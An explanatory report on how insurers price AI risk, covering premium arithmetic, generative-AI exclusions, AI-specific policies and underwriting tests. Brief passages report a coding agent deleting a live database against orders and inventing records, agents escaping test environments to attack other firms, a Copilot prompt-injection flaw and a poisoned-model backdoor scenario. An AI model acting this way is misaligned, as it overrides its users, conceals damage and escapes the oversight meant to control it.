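# How insurers, ratings agencies and political-risk firms price AI catastrophe and regulatory risk

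## How insurance puts a price on risk, and what makes AI hard to insure

Insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a known cost. A business pays a fixed premium, usually once a year, and the insurer promises to pay for certain kinds of loss up to a maximum called the policy limit. Businesses have long insured against fires and lawsuits, and more recently against hacking. A small market now exists for losses from AI too. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI failure with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that some insurers sell policies that name AI losses, while others are excluding them from their ordinary policies.

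The price of this cover matters beyond the insurance industry because companies have a reason to take more care if doing so lowers their premiums. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that insurers have encouraged safety this way before. Malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, and insurers and American anesthesiologists later responded by pooling claims records and drawing safety practices from them. Doctors who adopted the practices paid 15–25% less for cover. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which sells AI cover and so has an interest in the comparison.) Whether insurance can do the same for AI depends partly on who is buying. There are many thousands of similar deployers, such as banks that run customer-service chatbots, but only a handful of frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind,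 which train the most capable general models.

### Who sells what

Suppose the bank wants to buy cover for its chatbot, which would make it the policyholder. It would normally start with a broker, such as Marsh or Aon, which advises on what to buy and finds insurers willing to sell it. Brokers typically earn a percentage of the premium, according to Werner and Modlin's textbook on insurance pricing. They also argue with insurers over terms. Marsh's chief executive, for example, has warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

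Before an insurer sells a promise to pay, it decides whether to cover a customer, on what terms and at what price. This is called underwriting. For a new and technical risk, the insurer often delegates underwriting to a specialist agency (a "managing general agent"), which writes policies in the insurer's name and with the insurer's money at stake. Such agencies, including Armilla, AIUC and Testudo, dominate the market for policies that name AI. A reinsurer sells insurance to insurers, taking a share of losses that would otherwise be too large or too concentrated for one company.

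Three other kinds of firm sell opinions about risk. Risk modellers estimate how much one disaster could cost across thousands of policies. Ratings agencies, such as AM Best and S&P, grade the ability of insurers and other companies to meet their obligations. Political-risk consultancies forecast what governments will do, including what they will ban, fine or require. A bad forecast can damage these firms' reputations, but they don't have to pay for the losses they misjudged. An insurer that sets its price too low loses its own money, which is a good reason to take its prices seriously, though only for the losses it has agreed to cover.

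### Where an AI loss can land

Most companies that use AI have no AI-specific policy, but they may still be covered. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) notes that cyber and general liability policies already cover many AI risks. Which policy applies depends on what went wrong and who was harmed.

General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone, damages their property or, under the usual wording, defames them. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over false statements about it in Google's AI search results, and blames those statements for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. If any insurance covers a claim like this, it is general liability.

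Cyber insurance pays for data breaches, ransomware and network failures. Researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, known as EchoLeak, that exposed the assistant to hidden instructions without the user clicking on anything. If an attacker steals data this way, the insurer and the policyholder may disagree about whether planting text for an AI to read counts as "unauthorized access" to a computer system.

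Technology errors and omissions insurance covers technology companies when their products or services fail customers. A coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database after its user told it to change nothing, then invented about 4,000 records to fill the gap. A customer's lawsuit over such an incident would be an errors and omissions claim.

Directors' and officers' insurance protects a company's leaders, and often the company, against claims of mismanagement or misleading disclosure. The US Securities and Exchange Commission brought cases against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for overstating their use of AI, a practice known as AI-washing. These policies generally exclude knowing falsehoods, so a director who lied about AI would probably not be covered.

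Property insurance, unlike liability insurance, pays for damage to the policyholder's own buildings and equipment. AI has caused few such losses so far, but Trout and colleagues expect more as AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, move into factories, vehicles and buildings. For example, an agent could override a temperature limit and start a factory fire.

Insurers wrote most of these policies, and set the prices, with none of this in mind.

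### How a premium is built

An insurer has to set its price before it knows what its product will cost. In Werner and Modlin's basic formula, the premium equals expected losses plus the cost of handling claims, other expenses and a profit. Expected losses are the frequency of claims multiplied by their average size.

Take an insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in any year. It expects 10 losses costing $10 million, or $10,000 per policy. If it wants to keep 30% of each premium for everything other than losses, then the $10,000 must fit into the remaining 70%:

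premium = $10,000 ÷ (1 − 0.30) ≈ $14,300

The extra $4,300 pays for staff, lawyers, commissions and taxes. It also provides a return to the investors whose capital backs the policies. The insurer needs that capital because ten losses is only an average. Even if losses are independent, about one year in twelve will bring 15 or more, and claims alone will exceed the $14.3 million the insurer collected. Regulators typically require insurers to have enough money to survive a one-in-200 year, which for these policies means 19 losses, or $19 million.

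If expenses take $3,500 of each premium, about $10.8 million is left for claims, so investors must keep another $8.2 million available. In an average year, they earn the roughly $800 per policy left after expenses and claims. That is a return of a little under 10% on their capital, before any income from investing it.

A 30% margin is close to what insurers charge. *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026), a report from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, puts claims and the cost of handling them at 66.5% of premiums in 2025 and other expenses at 25.8%. Total costs were 92.9% of premiums, in the industry's best underwriting year for more than two decades. In 2022 they were 102.5%, and the industry made a profit only because of its investment income.

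This calculation assumes that the insurer knows the 1% figure and that claims on different policies are independent. If the true figure is 2%, the expected loss is $20,000 and a premium of $14,300 loses money in an ordinary year. Car insurers can estimate such figures from millions of past claims. AI insurers have few past claims, and those go out of date quickly as AI improves. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task a coding agent can finish unaided doubles about every four months. If one fault could trigger claims on all 1,000 policies at once, the expected loss on each would still be $10,000, but the insurer could owe $1 billion in a single year.

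### Three sizes of AI loss

"AI risk" can therefore mean very different things to an insurer. The most familiar is routine liability, where one company's system harms someone and that person claims. Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a refund that the airline's policy did not allow, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline honour it. Routine does not have to mean cheap. In 2025 a Florida jury awarded more than $240 million over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit. These losses are routine in the sense that one company's bad luck mostly leaves other companies' odds alone. (Mostly, because a court ruling on copyright can change the odds for every developer that trained on similar text.)

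Correlated losses occur when many policyholders depend on the same thing and it breaks. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, quoted by Leung and colleagues, thinks insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company but cannot readily price a model provider's mistake that spreads to many companies.

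*Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot*, an August 2026 article by the reinsurer Gen Re, illustrates the problem with invented but plausible numbers. An insurer has 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $2 million limit, and collects $150 million a year in premiums. It expects about 200 ordinary incidents costing $50 million in total, which it can price from its own records. But 4,000 of the policyholders use the same AI coding assistant, and someone has poisoned the underlying model so that it writes a backdoor into their software. No insurer has recorded such an event, so nobody can estimate its probability. The insurer can only calculate the most it would have to pay, which is 4,000 times $2 million, or $8 billion, more than 50 years of premiums.

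Societal catastrophe is larger still: a pandemic started with AI's help, the collapse of critical infrastructure, or an AI system that escapes human control. Trout and colleagues set the threshold at about $50 billion, and expect private insurers to offer some cover below it but almost none above it. They put American losses from the September 11 attacks at roughly $150 billion in today's money and from COVID-19 at roughly $20 trillion. The entire US property and casualty industry held $1.27 trillion of capital at the end of 2025, according to the NAIC.

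The $50 billion line is only a rule of thumb, and the size of a loss alone cannot justify it. American natural disasters cost insurers about $100 billion in 2025, and the industry still made money. But insurers have decades of records on storms and fires, and a wildfire in California does not damage houses in Ohio. Insurers call a loss of a few hundred million dollars a catastrophe, while people who work on AI policy usually reserve the word for events that affect a whole society.

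### What makes a risk insurable

In 1982 Baruch Berliner published criteria for telling insurable risks from uninsurable ones, and researchers have since applied them to cyber attacks, terrorism and pandemics. Leung and colleagues condense the criteria to six tests and use them to score chatbot errors and dependence on a shared model. The first two columns of answers below largely follow their scores. The last column extends their tests to a pandemic, which they do not score.

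| Test | Chatbot's false refund promise | Fault in a widely used model | AI-enabled pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the loss happen by chance? | Yes | Yes; customers do not choose the date | Doubtful; an attacker might |
| Can the insurer estimate its likelihood and size? | Yes | Partly; providers publish outage records, but serious failures are rare | No; there is no past case |
| Are losses independent of each other? | Yes | No; every user of the model is exposed at once | No |
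| Is there a ceiling on the loss? | Yes | No; the number of users keeps growing | No |
| Is there a premium that both sides would accept? | Yes | No; covering the worst case would cost more than customers would pay | No |
| Is the loss free of intent, and of any temptation to carelessness? | Yes | Yes for deployers, who do not control the model | No for the attacker; doubtful for the developer |

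The "yes" on estimating chatbot errors looks too optimistic. Leung and colleagues themselves note that no AI policy has a published claims history and that Armilla and AIUC have been selling theirs for less than two years. Several insurers are willing to bet on the odds of such errors by quoting a price, but that doesn't mean they know the odds.

Losses from a shared model have no ceiling for the market as a whole, but a single insurer can cap its own because it knows how many policies it has sold and can set a limit in each. In Gen Re's example, a clause that caps payment for losses from shared software at $100,000 per policy cuts the insurer's worst case from $8 billion to $400 million, however likely that worst case is. The insurer can then sell the policy safely, but its 4,000 customers carry almost all of the remaining loss.

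How much insurance encourages carelessness also depends on who buys it. A bank cannot make its supplier's model safer, so insuring the bank does little to reduce the effort that goes into the model. A frontier developer can make its own model safer, so its insurer has to worry about moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites another common list of requirements, two of which matter a good deal for AI. The first is many similar and independent customers, which an insurer can find among deployers but not among frontier developers. The second is that a loss have a definite time, place, amount and cause. EconoFact observes that it can be hard to prove whether AI had any part in a cyberattack. Proving this after a pandemic could be harder still, and a developer's liability insurer owes nothing unless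 someone can connect the outbreak to the developer's model.

### Insured loss and total harm

A premium reflects the insurer's estimate of insured losses, which can differ greatly from the harm an AI system does. Insured losses can exceed the harm, since an insurer may pay lawyers to defeat a claim from someone who suffered none. For the worst events, they are far smaller than the harm because the insurer does not pay for harm its policy excludes, harm to victims who never sue, or losses above the policy limit.

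Suppose a frontier developer buys liability cover with a $50 million limit, and its model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster for which the developer would be liable. If the disaster did $50 million of damage, the insurer's expected payment would be $50,000 a year. If it did $20 trillion of damage, as COVID-19 did in the United States, the expected harm would be $20 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payment would still be $50,000.

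## What policy wordings show: exclusions, silence and explicit AI cover

Most insurance policies still don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent coverage. Insurers can replace silent coverage by excluding AI losses or by covering them explicitly for a premium, and several large insurers are doing both.

### The three standard exclusions

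Most American insurers base their general liability policies on standard forms that the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts for the whole industry. PHL Firm, cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, estimates that ISO forms are the basis for roughly 82% of US property and casualty policies. Since January 2026 ISO has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI.

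The standard general liability policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", a group of mostly non-physical harms such as defamation, invasion of privacy and copying a competitor's slogan in an advertisement. According to the Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide for independent insurance agents, the forms work as follows:

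- CG 40 47 removes harm arising out of generative AI from both Coverage A and Coverage B.
- CG 40 48 removes it from Coverage B only.
- CG 35 08 amends a separate policy for products and completed work, and removes bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI.

Suppose a furniture maker asks a chatbot to write an advertisement, the chatbot produces a slogan that a rival already uses, and the rival sues for $2 million. The standard policy covers copying a slogan in an advertisement, so without an AI exclusion the insurer has to provide lawyers and pay any damages up to the policy limit. With either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48, the furniture maker pays for everything itself. CG 35 08 changes nothing, because a products policy does not cover advertising claims. None of the new forms would make a difference if the rival sued only for trademark infringement, because the standard policy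 already excludes trademark claims.

If the chatbot also writes the assembly instructions for a bunk bed and a child is hurt because it left out a step, the harm is bodily injury, so the relevant form is CG 35 08 rather than CG 40 48.

| Claim | General liability, no AI form | With CG 40 47 | With CG 40 48 | Products policy with CG 35 08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written advertisement copies a slogan | Covered | Excluded | Excluded | Never covered |
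| AI-written instructions lead to an injury | Covered | Excluded | Covered | Excluded |

All three forms define generative AI as any system that learns from data and can produce "content or responses", including but not limited to text, pictures, sound, video and computer code. The word "responses" could be read broadly. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI*, gives the example of a vision system on a production line that passes an entire defective run before anyone notices. An insurer could argue that "pass" is a response, although most engineers would not call the system generative AI because it only sorts good parts from bad ones.

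Trout and colleagues call the definition workable for an exclusion but too coarse for a policy that covers AI, because it groups a chatbot that only responds to questions with an agent that can move money. Gale (2025), in *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*, noted that insurers disagree on whether to exclude all AI or only generative AI.

### How far "arising out of" reaches

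If the forms excluded harm "caused by" generative AI, the insurer would have to show that the AI was a direct or main reason for the harm. "Arising out of" usually requires only a connection between the two. Florida's Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Taurus Holdings v. United States Fidelity and Guaranty* (2005). Cities had sued a gun maker over the costs of gun violence, and its insurance policies excluded injuries arising out of its products. The court held that the exclusion applied even though other people had fired the guns.

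If the furniture maker's copywriter asks a chatbot for ten slogans, dislikes them all, and writes an eleventh that resembles one of them, the insurer could say that the infringement arose out of AI, even though the copywriter caused it. Lathrop GPM, a law firm that advises policyholders, warns that even incidental use of an AI tool may trigger the exclusion, whether the company built the tool or bought it.

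The insurer would not necessarily win. Courts generally make insurers prove that an exclusion applies, and read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'* explains that coverage usually depends much more on the kind of legal claim than on the technology behind it. The rival may also not know that a chatbot was involved, and a plaintiff who does know has a reason not to mention it, because a defendant with insurance is more likely to be able to pay.

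Courts have so far given little guidance on how to interpret AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a partner at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that there was still no bellwether case. Lyons, writing in December, still describes the disputes as yet to come. McMullin expects the first disputes to involve directors' and officers' and errors and omissions policies, because so many AI lawsuits concern what companies have told shareholders and customers. The broker Gallagher counted 137% more AI-related lawsuits in 2025 than in 2024.

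Insurers and policyholders are also likely to dispute how many claims or events an AI failure counts as, because policies set limits and deductibles per claim or per event. Suppose a chatbot gives 500 customers the same wrong advice, each customer loses $8,000, and the policy has a $10,000 deductible for each claim. The insurer owes nothing if these count as 500 claims, but $3.99 million if they count as one. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Courts often look at whether losses happened close together in time and place, which is little help with software. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify how to count losses, for example by stating whether similar errors from one bad dataset are a single loss.

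### The "absolute" exclusions

Some insurers have gone much further than ISO. W.R. Berkley, a large American commercial insurer, has an exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies that applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". This includes all types of AI, whether the policyholder or someone else uses it. According to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, the wording also excludes claims over a company's statements about its AI plans, violations of AI laws, and orders to investigate or respond to AI's effects.

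*AI Exclusions* (Harrington, 2026) shows how broad this exclusion is by replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "computers". Nobody would buy a policy that excluded any use of a computer by anyone. The comparison is somewhat exaggerated today, since many business decisions still involve no AI, but it becomes more accurate every year.

Berkley's form excludes claims over a failure to detect AI content that someone else made, so it could affect even a company that uses no AI. If a criminal cloned a chief executive's voice and persuaded an employee to wire $5 million abroad, and shareholders sued the directors for lax controls, the directors might have to defend themselves without insurance.

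For other claims, the form removes less cover than it seems to. Directors' and officers' policies already exclude deliberate lies, so the form makes little difference to a company that knowingly invents an AI product. It matters more to a company that describes its AI honestly but wrongly, because an ordinary policy might have paid for its defence.

### From filing a form to using it

American insurers generally must file new wordings with state regulators. Trout and colleagues list W.R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance among the companies that have filed their own AI exclusions, and Leung and colleagues add AIG, Great American and Frederick Mutual. AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI is a far-reaching technology and that claims over it will probably increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

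Regulators appear to have rejected few of these filings, though estimates of how many they approved differ. Trout and colleagues put the approval rate at over 80%, citing an April 2026 report in The Information. Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, found that regulators had approved just over 41% and turned down less than 1%, according to the Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. The two counts probably treat undecided filings differently. Where regulators did object, their reasons included overly broad language, missing definitions of generative AI and conflicts with new state AI laws.

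These figures leave out much of the surplus lines market, where insurers cover unusual risks and generally do not need approval for their wordings. Some of those insurers used AI exclusions before ISO's forms became available.

An approved form may also never appear in a policy. The Big "I" calls such a form a "back-pocket tool". Insurers often file a batch of exclusions at once to keep their options open, then add them only to the policies of customers they are worried about. No public data show how often insurers have attached the AI forms. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write them, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of Testudo, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately, but Testudo sells the cover that the forms remove. McMullin also expects rapid adoption, though she says an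 insurer with a sweeping exclusion may lose customers to one without.

The filings show that insurers are most nervous about umbrella and excess policies, which accounted for about 40% of the generative AI exclusions in Insuraviews' data. These policies start paying only when a loss exceeds the limit of the policy beneath them. A company might have $1 million of ordinary liability cover that is silent on AI and $10 million of excess cover that excludes it. If an AI error cost the company $5 million, it would have to pay $4 million itself even if the ordinary policy paid its full $1 million. Seven insurers made more than 60% of the filings, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28%.

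The exclusions also do not remove cover that companies have already bought. Many general liability policies cover harm that happened during the policy year, whenever the claim arrives. If a chatbot's advice injured someone in 2025, the insurer may still have to pay under the 2025 policy, even if the 2026 policy excludes such claims. Insurers will therefore be dealing with silent AI cover for years.

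### Where policies are still silent

In cyber insurance, by contrast, most insurers that have addressed AI have added wording to confirm that they still cover it, according to Alexandra Bretschneider, a broker quoted in Davis's *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance*. Fenwick considers cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for AI risks, because insurers see an AI-assisted break-in or a deepfake fraud as a new version of something they already insure.

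This helps with attacks but not with mistakes. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* points out that a chatbot's false statement is not a cyber incident or a data breach in the usual sense, so it will not normally trigger a cyber policy. Attacks and mistakes are harder to tell apart when an AI agent is involved, because the agent may do damage with access its owner gave it, without anyone breaking in. Saini reports that agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic escaped controlled test environments and attacked other companies without instruction. For the companies attacked, that looks like an ordinary intrusion, but a business whose own agent goes wrong inside its network may have a much weaker claim.

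Errors and omissions insurance suits mistakes better, but Ropes & Gray warns that these policies were written before there were systems that can give different answers to the same question, and that insurers are adding exclusions to them too.

One AI tool, such as one that screens job applicants, can also lead to claims under several policies. If a rejected candidate alleges discrimination, the claim would go to the company's employment practices policy or its directors' and officers' policy, according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026). If the tool leaks applicants' data, that may be a cyber claim. If the company had told investors that the tool was unbiased, they may sue its directors. Each insurer can narrow its policy without checking what the others are doing. Fenwick adds that insurers often do this by changing a definition or application question instead of adding a clause headed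 "AI exclusion", so a company may discover the gap only when it makes a claim.

A policy's silence on AI can help the policyholder. Lathrop GPM suggests that the rush to add exclusions implies that policies without them may cover AI losses. Policyholders' lawyers will surely make this argument, but it is not very strong, because an insurer might exclude a loss it believes it never covered simply to avoid a lawsuit over the question.

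### Policies that name AI

The products below are the main ones whose coverage Leung and colleagues and the Big "I" describe, and each covers something different.

| Product and launch | What it pays for | Published limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure, 2018 | An AI system that performs worse than its seller guaranteed | A limit for each guarantee |
| Armilla AI Liability, April 2025 | Liability for model errors and agent failures | Up to $25 million since January 2026 |
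| AIUC, July 2025 | An agent's false statements, infringement of intellectual property and data leaks | Up to $50 million; tied to an audit against AIUC's own standard |
| Coalition deepfake endorsement, December 2025 | The cost of responding to a deepfake | An addition to a cyber policy |
| Testudo, January 2026 | Claims over generative AI errors, infringement, defamation, injury, property damage and data disclosure | Does not insure AI developers or companies that modify models |

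Munich Re's product backs a company's guarantee of how well its AI will perform, so it can pay without a customer suing. For example, a seller of fraud-detection software might promise to catch 95% of fraudulent payments. If the software catches only 90%, the seller compensates its customers as promised and Munich Re covers the cost. Armilla, AIUC and Testudo sell something closer to ordinary liability insurance, which pays when someone makes a claim against the policyholder.

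These products can cover less than their names suggest. Coalition's endorsement pays for dealing with a faked video of a chief executive, but the policyholder's crime insurance determines whether it recovers money an employee wired to the fraudster. Testudo's policy is "claims-made", so it covers only claims that arrive while it is in force. A company that drops the policy may therefore have no cover for a mistake its chatbot made a year earlier.

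Testudo turns away developers because it considers them already covered by technology errors and omissions policies. That was a reasonable assumption in 2025, but it looks weaker as insurers add AI exclusions to those policies.

The highest published limit was still $50 million in July 2026, when Trout and colleagues described it as one or two orders of magnitude below what the largest deployments will need, which implies a need for between $500 million and $5 billion. They also call existing policies expensive, scarce and often narrow. AIUC, where Trout works, would benefit from a larger market, but Fenwick, which sells no insurance, agrees that companies have not yet widely adopted these products.

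Some insurers exclude AI risks from some policies and cover them in others. AXA is among the most frequent filers of generative AI exclusions, but its AXA XL division has sold a generative AI addition to its cyber policies since 2024. The Information reported in April 2026 that Chubb had won approval to drop AI cover, but Chubb also takes part in a Google Cloud insurance programme that added AI cover in 2025. These companies seem to regard AI risks as insurable, but want to remove them from policies priced without them and cover them where they can charge for doing so and limit what they pay.

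### A map of what is covered

Leung and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to work out which AI losses insurance now covers. They compared 55 threats with 14 explicit AI products, six ordinary kinds of policy and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently marked each combination as covered, silent, excluded or lacking a public position, with AI models helping to find sources and check consistency. They discussed disagreements and chose the more cautious answer if they still could not agree.

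| Public position | Combinations | Share of all 1,430 | Share of the 461 with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | 67.8% | n/a |

The 52.7% describes the products in the sample, not a typical company's chance of being covered. More than half of those products exist specifically to insure AI, and most companies own none of them. A policy with a handful of customers counts as much as ordinary cyber insurance. The researchers also counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it. They acknowledge that the policies themselves would support fewer findings of coverage, and call their figure an upper bound.

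The count of 91 exclusions may be too low. The researchers marked ISO's forms as excluding only three of the 55 threats, because they counted only what the public wording directly names. They marked Berkley's absolute exclusion as excluding 39. If a court read "arising out of generative AI" so broadly that ISO's forms also excluded 39, the total would rise to 127.

Explicit AI cover is concentrated on routine liability and mostly omits correlated losses. Nine products claim to cover intellectual property infringement, and eight claim to cover false statements. None claims to cover "shadow AI", where employees use tools their employer has not approved, and several exclusions rule it out. An insurer can hardly assess a system that its customer does not know about. No product covers the combined losses that result when a model used by customers of many insurers fails.

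### Do exclusions discourage care?

An exclusion offers no discount for safety, because a bank that tests its chatbot every week loses the same cover as one that has never tested it. Trout and colleagues also describe exclusions as a way of leaving the market with no clear way to return, since an insurer that stops paying AI claims stops learning from them.

But silent cover offers no discount for care either, because neither the careful bank nor the careless one was paying for AI risk. Trout and colleagues accept that, in this respect, exclusions are a healthy correction. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects exclusions to create "repurchase demand", as companies try to buy back the cover they have lost. Lam similarly argues that without exclusions, a nervous underwriter might refuse to insure a company at all.

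The strength of this defence depends on whether companies buy the cover back. In a Geneva Association survey cited by Trout and colleagues, over 90% of business leaders said they needed insurance tailored to generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But respondents were not committing to buy anything, and sales so far appear modest. A company without cover still has a reason to be careful, because it is risking its own money, but it gets no premium discount for adding safeguards and no insurer checks whether they work.

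AI exclusions may not remove cover for every customer or every use. If underwriters attach them only to customers that worry them, a company can keep its cover by giving underwriters less cause for concern. This rewards safety crudely, and might reward being in a low-risk industry just as much. Insuraviews expects some insurers to exclude AI but restore cover for uses that a company discloses and can have audited. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan describe endorsements already coming onto the market that restore AI cover under specific conditions. Conditional cover has more potential than selective exclusions to make companies safer, because a company would know in advance what it had to do.

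John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, objects mainly to the broad exclusions. In October 2026 he said there had been very few claims so far, and called for a more nuanced look at how AI changes companies' risks and how losses could accumulate. The shortage of claims does not settle whether the exclusions are justified, because it also makes AI cover hard to price. His colleague Nick Studer made the stronger argument that much AI risk is a development of risks insurers already cover, and that it will be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the causes of those losses. As a broker, Marsh has reason to want policies that its clients will value. But it also stands to earn commissions on the AI policies that companies buy to replace lost cover, so its objection to exclusions is not simply self-interested.

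Studer makes a good argument against excluding everything that AI touches, but it does not rule out narrower exclusions. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers cover AI but exclude losses that originate in a model provider's failures, such as an outage or a defect in the model. A bank would then stay insured for how it sets up and supervises its chatbot, which it controls, but not for faults in a model it rents. However, their list of provider failures includes the model's false statements, which are a large part of what a chatbot owner wants to insure against. When a chatbot invents a refund policy, the model may be at fault, or the bank may have given it the wrong documents. It is often impossible to tell which without detailed technical logs, so the insurer and the bank would argue over the claim instead of the policy's wording.

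## How underwriters rate an AI system: questionnaires, tests and certificates

An insurer that agrees to cover AI still has to decide how much to charge each customer. Suppose a bank applies to insure a chatbot that answers customers' questions and can refund small fees. Like most applications for business insurance, this one starts with a questionnaire.

### What underwriters ask

Some questions are the usual ones about revenue, industry and customers. Trout and colleagues list others that matter for AI agents: whether customers use the system directly, whether it recommends actions or takes them, how closely people supervise it, whether it works with other agents, and how open-ended its task is. The bank's chatbot has a narrow task, but it talks to the public and moves money. If the bank used the same model only to summarise documents for its own lawyers, a mistake would be less likely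 to become a claim, because a lawyer could catch it first.

The industry matters too, because an error in financial services can lead to lawsuits, regulatory action and market losses, while an error in managing a shop's stock mostly costs the shop money.

The underwriter then asks how the bank prevents and catches mistakes. Relevant controls include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, the ability to restore an earlier version, logs of incidents and near misses, and rules for handing a customer over to a person. Trout and colleagues think some of the most useful questions are about the people in charge, such as what authority they have and whether they can explain basic safeguards.

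One such safeguard is the "rule of two", which says that an agent should have at most two of three powers: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. The bank's chatbot has all three, because it reads customers' messages, sees their accounts and issues refunds. Someone might trick it into giving away money or data by hiding instructions in a message. A manager who knew the rule might require an employee to approve each refund.

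An ordinary cyber insurance application would miss most of this risk. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to give underwriters evidence about AI risk, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026. In 329 of them, no standard cyber control would have helped (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*). Multi-factor login, for example, can confirm who is using a chatbot, but not that its answers are correct. The figure may overstate the gap, because Kenneally used databases of AI failures, which probably miss many ordinary hacks that involved AI.

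Applicants often answer even a good questionnaire incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose, and their answers describe the system on only one day of the year. Trout and colleagues therefore want underwriters to rely more on tests.

### What tests can add

A benchmark gives many models the same questions, so an underwriter can compare their scores. The scores are of limited use for pricing the risk of the bank's chatbot, because the questions have little to do with bank fees. A performance evaluation measures how often the chatbot fails at the work it will do, for example by asking it typical questions about fees and counting the wrong answers.

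In red teaming, testers try to make the system fail to find out how much damage an attacker could do. They might spend ten messages trying to persuade the chatbot to reveal another customer's balance, since a model that refuses at first sometimes complies later. Chaos testing means breaking one part of a system on purpose. If the chatbot gets account data from another agent, testers could corrupt that data and see whether the chatbot detects the error or starts issuing refunds to the wrong people.

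The tests need to cover the chatbot as the bank has set it up, because two systems that use the same model can fail at very different rates if they have different instructions, documents and permissions. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, held a consultation called *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. AIUC argued in its response that testing only the underlying model cannot show whether a company has adequate control of its own system. A frontier developer's safety tests are therefore a poor substitute for testing its customers' products.

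AIUC's founders hope that tests can make up for the lack of claims records. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, co-founder Rajiv Dattani said red teaming and other evaluations create "a massive pool of synthetic data" that insurers can put straight into their pricing models. (The interviewer had invested in AIUC, and said so.)

### From a score to a premium

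Trout and colleagues propose a schematic formula for turning this information into a price:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The values below are invented for illustration.

| Term | Meaning | Value for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Average cost of a failure | $2,000 |
| Probability | Chance that any one task fails | 1 in 10,000 |
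| Exposure | Tasks per year | 1 million |
| System | Adjustment for design and safeguards | 0.8 |
| Sector | Adjustment for the industry | 1.5 |
| Accumulation | Charge for the risk of many policyholders having losses at once | 1.2 |
| Profit margin | Share of the premium kept as profit | 20% |

The insurer expects 100 failures a year, which cost $200,000 in total. The three adjustments raise this to $288,000, and the margin raises it to $360,000:

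$2,000 × 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = $200,000

$200,000 × 0.8 × 1.5 × 1.2 = $288,000

$288,000 ÷ (1 − 0.20) = $360,000

The formula leaves out the insurer's expenses. With the 30% margin used earlier for expenses and profit together, the bank would pay about $411,000.

The system adjustment lowers the bank's premium to reflect its safeguards. Without it, the premium would be $450,000, so the safeguards save the bank $90,000 a year. Discounts of this size have precedents. Trout and colleagues cite differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance and discounts of up to 25% in cyber insurance. But an insurer should not count the same safeguard twice. If a filter has already reduced the failure rate in tests, the probability term already includes the discount, and the bank should not get another one for having the filter.

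Insurers also need different kinds of evidence for each term. They can often estimate severity from figures that predate AI, since a chatbot that copies protected text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so. Red teaming can help them estimate the worst case. They usually estimate exposure from a company's size or revenue, which is a poor measure of how much it uses AI. Trout and colleagues would prefer insurers to get usage data from model providers, much as some commercial vehicle insurers collect driving data. Companies that use AI only a little would then stop subsidising those that use it constantly.

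Probability is the hardest term to estimate, and an error in it carries straight through to the premium.

### How many tests are enough

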